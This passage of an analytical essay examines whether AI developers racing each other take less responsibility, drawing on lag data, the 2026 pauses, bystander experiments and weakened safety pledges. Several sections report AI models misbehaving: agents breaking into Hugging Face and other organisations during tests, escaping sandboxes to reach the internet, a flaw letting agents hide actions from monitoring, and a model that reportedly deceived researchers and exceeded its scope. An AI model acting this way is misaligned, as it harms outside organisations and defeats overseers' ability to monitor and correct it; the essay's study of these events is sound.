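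Concern for later generations therefore doesn't settle how fast AI should develop. But it makes the number of patients an early launch would save much less important than whether a slower pace would reduce the risks of the launch faster than other dangers accumulated.

### An inherited race

Developers can also say that they inherited the race from others. Gardiner shows how such a claim could work. Suppose one generation could have kept warming below a critical threshold but did nothing. A later generation faces conditions so terrible that it has to burn even more fossil fuel to protect itself, which harms the people who come after it. If self-defence can sometimes justify harming innocent people, the later generation may have done nothing wrong. The earlier generation did wrong, in part because it forced that choice on the later one.

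An inherited situation can excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong, but only within limits. For example, a woman inherits a chemical plant with a cracked tank from her father. She keeps the pumps running because the tank would burst if she stopped them, although a little poison leaks into the river every day. The villagers downstream should blame her father for the leak, but they should blame her if she hasn't begun to drain the tank after five years, or if she builds a second one because the business is profitable.

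The race that some leading figures in AI now face is largely of their own making. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried about Google's lead. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Gardiner allows that a generation can put itself in a position where every choice harms somebody. A founder in that position may still be right to continue if stopping would make things worse, but has to answer for the earlier decisions that led there. A researcher who joined last year has a much better claim to have inherited the problem.

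The generations Gardiner describes can't negotiate with the people who left them the problem or with those who will inherit it. But nearly everyone who started the AI race is still alive, and many of them still run the companies, so AI developers can negotiate. The longer they go without seriously trying to end the race, the weaker the excuse that somebody else started it.

### Who could speak for later people

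Jonas doubted that representative government could protect the future, because officials answer only to people alive now. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner (2017) argues that existing institutions crowd out concern for later generations. He thinks people should accept responsibility for the future and delegate it to institutions designed for the purpose. He has proposed a global constitutional convention to create them, but no government has called one.

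Several countries have created public offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission in 2001 but didn't replace the commissioner when his five-year term ended. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman in 2008, then downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012. These offices were easy to weaken because future generations couldn't object.

A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The government cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered.

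A German lawsuit had a clearer result. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law postponed too many emissions cuts until after 2030, which would restrict people's freedom later. Parliament responded by raising its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%. The court based its ruling on the rights of young people who were already alive, so it didn't need to decide whether the unborn have rights.

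Children could make a similar claim about AI, since many forecasts put the danger within their lifetimes. They would have more difficulty in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case brought by 21 young people. The judges accepted that climate change was harming some of them, but said the remedy the plaintiffs wanted had to come from politicians or voters.

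## Does one developer's restraint change the outcome?

Later generations have to rely on someone alive today choosing to slow down. The replaceability argument depends on whether it would help if a single developer did so, which is a question of fact.

A developer that slows down could affect catastrophic risk in three ways. It could delay when anyone first reaches a dangerous capability. It could let another company, which might be more careful or less careful, take the lead. And it could change what its rivals and governments do.

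### The delay before a rival catches up

If the leading developer stops and its closest rival continues at the same speed, the next advance is delayed by at most the time the rival was behind. Suppose the rival is seven weeks behind. A two-week pause delays the advance by two weeks, and the leader still makes it first. A year-long pause delays it by only seven weeks, because the rival makes it instead.

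The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

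That median describes models, and the model that takes the lead can come from the same company as the one it beats. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o3-pro comes straight after OpenAI's o3, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before o3 beat it. The index also dates models by their release, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how far apart the companies are.

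If several companies stopped together, the delay would depend on which companies kept going. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate analysis, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows the longest delay each kind of pause could cause if everyone else continued at the same speed.

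| Length of pause | One company stops, with a rival 7 weeks behind | All closed developers stop, with open-weight models 4 months behind | All American developers stop, with Chinese models 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 7 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 7 weeks | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 7 weeks | 4 months | 7 months |

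The real lags may be longer. Epoch also measured the open-weight gap at eight points on its index, and the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months.

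All these figures also describe followers that had leaders to copy. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, and Financial Express reported that Anthropic said Chinese companies had tried to extract capabilities from its models. If the leaders stopped, their rivals would have nothing newer to copy and might slow down too. But Karnofsky expects that the rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire, which could speed them up. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because there has not been a long pause.

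Delaying a model's release by even a few months could be useful. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A developer can't take back a model like this once people have downloaded it, so any delay gives defenders more time to prepare.

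### Who takes the lead

A two-week pause will rarely change who leads. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress add about half a point on Epoch's index, much less than Epoch's range of uncertainty for one model, GPT-5.5, which is about ten points wide. A company that paused for several months could easily lose the lead. The danger would then depend on how careful the new leader was, which Epoch's index doesn't measure.

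The lead among AI developers has changed hands 17 times in under three years, so companies that fell behind have had many chances to regain it. OpenAI, for example, lost it to Google in March 2025 and had it back in April. Companies often talk as if losing the lead would be permanent, but a developer that gives this as its reason for refusing to pause for a month has to explain why it couldn't catch up again.

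If AI systems start to do most of the research, the company with the best system might improve it faster than anyone else could, and a small lead could become permanent. The history of the index would then be a poor guide, and the leader would lose much more by pausing than it would now.

### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, AI employees called for a slowdown in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, but they couldn't commit their employers to anything. Within about two months, several of their chief executives had endorsed the idea. The attack on Hugging Face also happened that July, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

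After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August.

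The new precautions will outlast the pause. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in tests, and it estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that permanently commits that much computing power to monitoring may give up more than one that pauses for two weeks.

No rival announced that it was matching OpenAI's two-week pause, but none had much opportunity, because the pause was apparently already over when OpenAI described it publicly on 18 August. xAI released a new model on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, but it must have been preparing the release for some time.

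On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its higher-risk environments. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so it had its own reasons to stop and may not have been responding to OpenAI. The next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*.

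OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI still launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the pause began. A developer can keep selling models it has already trained, so its customers may hardly notice a short pause in training.

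Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. OpenAI's pause became public only around 25 September, so Anthropic probably didn't know about it and probably wasn't taking advantage of OpenAI's restraint.

OpenAI's 11-day training pause was useful whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments, and some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli has since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause made other companies' systems slightly safer too. When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had internet access.

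OpenAI may not have found everything. On 22 October, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

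### Amodei's essay and the pledges

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Martin recounts that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with his call for a slower pace, but public agreement alone does not show that restraint spreads.

The firm commitments were narrower. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but this didn't require either company to train more slowly or release fewer models.

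The debate may still have hurt AI companies financially. Their shares fell that week, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, which the company has since put off until 2027. Anthropic went ahead with plans to list in November, so OpenAI's delay, if it was restraint, didn't lead Anthropic to wait.

Trump dismissed the dangers Amodei described, saying they "won't happen", according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. But seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord, which includes a request for outside evaluators. Amodei may have influenced the accord, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

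### GPT-6.1 Astra and the months since

The clearest case of a company giving up a product came at the end of September, when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Gangwar relays a report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

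OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI evidently remained competitive even though its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model, depending on which day in October it had originally chosen.

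Anthropic hasn't obviously slowed down either. METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate is rough, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

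Most of the year that METR examined came before the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, and the speed-up might have been larger without the essay, so METR's finding doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored him. But it shows how large a slowdown would have to be. If Anthropic halved its pace, it would only return to roughly its speed of a year earlier, when people were already worried.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This concern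 is reasonable, but it creates a problem for mutual restraint, because the details that would let rivals verify a company's pace may also help them overtake it.

### Whether the evaluators have arrived

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The six-member team has company hardware, office space and many of the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

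This arrangement is separate from the one behind METR's heavily redacted study, and its terms are better. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. No other evaluator has this much access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

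Anthropic compares the team to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of procedure. He says six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, though he would still rather have them there than not.

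OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the critic thezvi approves of all four but says their access is nothing like an employee's. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, but Transluce gets only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

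Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. They may resent the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, specifically says that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised much more. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, because the Accord calls for an independent evaluator but doesn't specify how much access the evaluator should have. Google and xAI signed the same document, so it doesn't oblige them to offer employee-level access either.

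### What would count as reciprocity

Each side can find support in these events. *The Indian Express* sees the executives' agreement as a "precious window" for better regulation and suggests making the evaluator pledge compulsory. Altman responded quickly to Amodei, and both companies had signed up outside assessors by mid-November, which fits this reading. Even OpenAI's weaker version gives outsiders more access than they had in the summer.

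Financial Express argues that the collective action problem limits what voluntary restraint can achieve, and Kim takes a similar view in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. They could cite the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing models, and that OpenAI's assessors got less access than Altman had promised. Financial Express imagines a developer that spends an extra six months on safety testing while its competitors carry on, but neither company did anything like that in 2026.

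The sceptics have the better case on speed, but there is little evidence for either side. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and each followed trouble with the company's own models. They show that a developer will stop some work when its systems misbehave, but not that it would stop because a rival had, or that rivals would exploit a long pause. We also can't observe what would have happened in 2026 if OpenAI had carried on and everything else had stayed the same.

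A better test would begin with a pause that rivals knew about in advance and that lasted longer than the leader's usual advantage, say three months. Researchers would then look for a competitor that slowed down to its own disadvantage without having had an incident of its own. If a competitor cut the computing power it used for training and increased it again when the first company resumed, reciprocity would be the most likely explanation. If it changed nothing, the first company's restraint would have produced a delay but no cooperation. If it sped up or brought forward its launches, the pause might have made the danger worse.

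One such episode could be a coincidence, so convincing evidence would need several, at different companies and different times. Somebody would also need to measure each company's pace of development from the inside. METR has shown at Anthropic that outsiders can do this. OpenAI's four agreements cover how its models behave and how well it tests and monitors them, but not its pace.

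## Do developers in a race in fact take less responsibility?

A company might keep up with its rivals because their presence makes it feel less responsible for the danger. It might instead accept its responsibility but want the money more, or sincerely believe that its pace is safe. Each attitude could lead to the same training schedule, so a company's pace wouldn't reveal its attitude. Psychologists can study individuals more easily, because they can change how many other people are present and watch what each person does.

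### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

In 1964, a newspaper reported that 38 people had seen or heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping her. The report was wrong, but it led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to test whether people help less when others could help instead. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One of these recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. The real student couldn't hear how anyone else was reacting, and had to leave the room to fetch help.

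| People in the discussion, including the victim | Helped before the seizure ended | Helped within six minutes | Average time to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| 3 | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| 6 | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one, but the differences between them were large. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, and they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn about whether to help. A person can therefore be very worried about a danger without accepting responsibility for dealing with it, and this may be true of an executive who publishes an anxious essay about AI.

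Evidence from real conflicts looks more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in England, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and help was more likely when more people were present.

These findings are easier to reconcile once we notice that Philpot's team measured whether anyone helped, while Darley and Latané measured whether a particular person did. If every voice on the intercom had belonged to a real student who was as likely to help as the actual participant, the chance that at least one would act before the seizure ended would have been 85% with one potential helper, 86% with two and 84% with five. The victim's chance of getting help would have hardly changed as the group grew, even though each student became much less likely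 to help.

A weakening of individual responsibility that makes little difference in an emergency could be disastrous in an AI race, because one helper can save a seizure victim, but one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers decide independently whether to hold back a dangerous model. If each has an 85% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five will is 44%. If each has a 62% chance, it falls to 9%, and at 31% it is 0.3%.

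It is less certain whether developers' sense of responsibility weakens in the same way. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that other people's presence matters less when the situation is clearly dangerous and when the bystanders aren't strangers. Frontier developers know one another, and several of their leaders say the danger is grave, so on this evidence the effect should be fairly weak among them. But the students in the seizure experiment only had to walk down a corridor, whereas a company that stops might lose its business. Developers also make money from the technology that creates the danger, while the students gained nothing from the seizure.

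Groups may also fail to act because each member takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. This apparently happened when Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where three students at a time were filling in a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. AI companies in late 2026 don't seem to have this problem, because their employees have made their alarm public. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

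### An experiment with a race in it

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a situation closer to that of the developers. It recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied.

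A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

The incentives are clearest for two players who never change their choice. Under the rules, each player can expect these points over nine rounds, the average length of a race.

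| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A separate test of how much each player liked taking risks didn't predict their choices either.

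The results in the paper's title come from later, exploratory analysis. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In the most detailed versions of the analysis, this raised the odds by 80% to 90%, enough to turn an even chance into about 65%. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the analysis estimated that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

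Copying an Unsafe rival doesn't show that a player felt less responsible. In the 60% and 90% games, the best reply to a rival who never changes is to copy the rival, as in RAND's model of two countries. A player who switched to Unsafe may simply have worked this out. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody in the experiment was responsible for a stranger's safety.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that every player had a rival, so they couldn't compare racing with working alone. Their results support the models in which one side's recklessness encourages the other's, but they don't show that competition itself makes people careless. An experiment on responsibility would need to put somebody outside the race at risk of harm, and compare people who work alone with people who have one rival or five. Even then, the results might not apply to companies, which have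 lawyers, a board and months to think, whereas the players in this experiment had a few minutes and small sums at stake.

### What AI developers say about their own part

Researchers can study the people who build AI more directly by interviewing them, but interviews show what people say about their responsibility, not what they would do. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, whose products combine many pieces of software that other people wrote. Under guidelines on responsible AI, engineers should consider how their systems might do harm. Those interviewed often thought that these questions were outside their responsibility, or that they had no power to deal with them.

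Tricia Griffin of Maastricht University found more mixed results. In 2022 she interviewed 40 developers and asked most of them whether they could halt a project to investigate a possible harm. Of the 37 who answered, 17 said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they couldn't. When she asked what developers should be able to do, 16 of the 35 who answered said they should be able to stop the work themselves, and 18 said they should only be able to pass the decision upwards. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* quotes her view that developers divide their work into compartments but "realise that they have ethical agency".

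Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, Excuses*, connected findings like these with the problem of many hands, a phrase that was theirs and not the developers'. They reread existing studies of developers, 12 of them according to Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* (2025), and did no new interviews. They found four common excuses: that the developers had not intended the harm, could not have foreseen it, were following orders, or were part of a process that made it inevitable.

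Devdiscourse describes the appeal to inevitability as a claim that progress always brings some bias or unemployment. Unlike the replaceability argument, which it resembles, this claim doesn't depend on a rival. The other excuses mostly direct attention to managers or users, so these studies are evidence of diffusion within a company and along its supply chain. They provide little evidence about whether a chief executive feels less responsible because of other chief executives. Griffin also interviewed most of her participants before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and she recruited them from many industries, not specifically from frontier companies.

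Executives can also direct attention to users. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts an interview in which Amodei was asked about an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system or what part it might have played. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines, because a human had kept the final decision. His answer concerns how responsibility is divided between a supplier and a customer, and a company with no competitors could give the same answer.

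### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

According to a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". This would be strong evidence that competition wears down responsibility if it were true, but the claim seems to combine two separate counts.

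The number nine probably comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which found that 12 companies had published safety policies and that nine of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The nine belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The count does not show whether the companies later weakened their policies. The 12 companies include Naver and Cohere but not DeepSeek, so they are not simply the leading AI companies.

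The term "goalposts" probably comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line. At least one of its seven reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". So these two counts support a figure of four of nine. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades depend partly on those opinions, but anyone can check the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in the companies' own documents.

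The four companies also changed mainly what they had promised to do when a model became too dangerous, rather than how much danger they considered too much. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, although he credits it for saying so openly and in advance.

A company can also keep its rule but not apply it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects examples for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. In August 2025, xAI published a policy that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Adding xAI to the other four would make five of nine.

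Gallagher's other cases are closer to disputes about interpretation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as highly capable at cyberattacks but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought this required. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous. The same month, Google released an improved version of its Deep Think system and relied on a safety evaluation of an earlier model. Google said it had done further tests, but outsiders could not see them.

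A company can revise its safety policy without taking less responsibility. Anthropic had found its original thresholds too vague to apply, and a company that learns something about its models ought to be able to change its rules. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 policies and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They warn that unless companies publish their changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is an improvement or an excuse.

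The caption also gives competitive pressure as a cause, and the evidence for this is better for some companies than for others. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive explained that it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals' behaviour into its policy. If several companies have such clauses, which GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines, each company that uses one to weaken its policy could give the next a reason to do the same.

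### Who answered for the break-ins of 2026

A company's response to an actual accident is a different kind of evidence, because the company has to describe its own role. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

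The company that suffered the attack therefore made it public before OpenAI had identified itself as the source. This looks more like poor monitoring than concealment, but poor monitoring is still a failure of responsibility in a company that was deliberately testing whether its models could break into computers. It also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's later proposal for compulsory notices after such break-ins, because a developer can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

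According to The Decoder, OpenAI said its models had been extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI had made one of the models, which was unreleased, less likely to refuse requests. An account of what the models were trying to do helps engineers fix them but doesn't settle who was to blame. People at OpenAI chose the test, reduced the refusals and decided how securely to isolate the models.

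Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Anthropic's delay was longer than OpenAI's, up to three and a half months for the earliest case, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of that time Anthropic knew about it. What happened at OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic to check its records, or to disclose something it had already found.

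Calling a test "misconfigured" can obscure the roles of the people who set it up, approved it and should have been watching it. Following Dennis Thompson's advice to describe an outcome more exactly, an investigator could ask who checked that the test had no route to real organisations, and who had the authority to stop it. Under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, a court would also ask what the developer had reason to know.

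Neither company's explanation depends on a competitor, since a test can be misconfigured, or a model can pursue its task too far, whether or not a rival is about to release something. Both companies also acknowledged that the models were theirs. Developers do cite their rivals to explain why they haven't slowed down, so they may accept less responsibility for the pace of the race than for an accident that investigators can trace to one of them. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, though, and either would have found it hard to deny its part once the evidence existed. A harm that several developers had contributed to would be a harder test of whether they take responsibility.

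### Diffusion, self-interest or disagreement

If having rivals weakens a company's sense of responsibility, the company should neglect even cheap precautions as it gains more rivals. A company acting from ordinary self-interest should keep the cheap precautions and drop the expensive ones. It would drop them even without rivals if they cost more than they were worth to the company, although competition would give it more to lose by going slowly. A company that sincerely disagrees about the danger should act on its beliefs, and change its behaviour when those beliefs change.

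The record of broken pledges is most consistent with self-interest. A promise to pause is about the most burdensome promise a developer can make, and the four companies weakened theirs. Over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, they published fuller safety frameworks, which are much less burdensome. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Because they made it before the pledges were weakened, it deserves more weight than an explanation offered afterwards. They reasoned that investors paying for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate a safety policy that reduced their returns.

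Anthropic's response to California's SB 53 supports the same conclusion. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept the detailed commitments but wasn't legally binding. Companies normally try to reduce their legal exposure, and the bystander effect isn't needed to explain that.

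Money also helps explain why agreement in September led to so little slowing. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the profit motive and planned share offerings among the obstacles, along with competition and Trump's opposition. It also notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. Days after the leaders' statements, none of the companies had named a model that it would delay as part of the effort, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

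But self-interest doesn't explain everything. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reported. Anthropic must have known that a competitor could step in, but it refused anyway and lost government business. Neither diffusion of responsibility nor a simple desire for revenue would explain that choice, though a reputation for principle can also be valuable to a company.

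Sincere disagreement is plainly part of the explanation too. The Future of Life Institute says leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and it gave the company the lowest grade of the nine it assessed. Mistral told Axios that its customers can build their own safety controls into its open models, and that it would be risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Even people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about its aim. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberately controlling the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

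Amodei says that his view changed with the evidence. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or do much deception or hacking, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. By September 2026 he thought the situation "totally different". Anthropic had replaced its pause pledge with a weaker one only seven months earlier, so given his growing concern, it is hard to attribute that change to a belief that the danger was small. Anthropic could have weakened the pledge despite such concern because it sincerely believed that pausing alone would do no good, or because it wanted to slow down only when rivals had to slow down too.

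The differences between companies in the same race are evidence that competition alone doesn't determine how much responsibility they take. The Future of Life Institute's grades run from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These companies don't all face identical pressure, and the grades reward published documents as well as good conduct, but Anthropic and xAI still differ more than they should if competition were the only cause.

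Felt diffusion is the hardest of the three to detect, because it concerns what people think when they make decisions. Internal messages would be better evidence than public statements. If a lawsuit forced companies to disclose those messages, they might show whether staff skipped a precaution because it was expensive, because they thought it useless, or because they assumed somebody else would take care of it.

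Cheap precautions offer the best clue for now to whether developers in a race take less responsibility, because cost can't explain skipping them. Putting one senior executive in charge of risk costs a company almost nothing compared with a training run, and makes it much harder for everyone to assume that the job belongs to someone else. When Stelling and colleagues examined 12 developers' safety policies in 2025, only Anthropic's described such a role in detail, and the median score on this point was zero. Seven policies scored zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Some companies may have had people doing these jobs without mentioning them in the policy, and others may have preferred not to name anyone whom a court could later hold responsible. But where nobody clearly has the job of saying no, Darley and Latané would have expected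 people to wait for each other.
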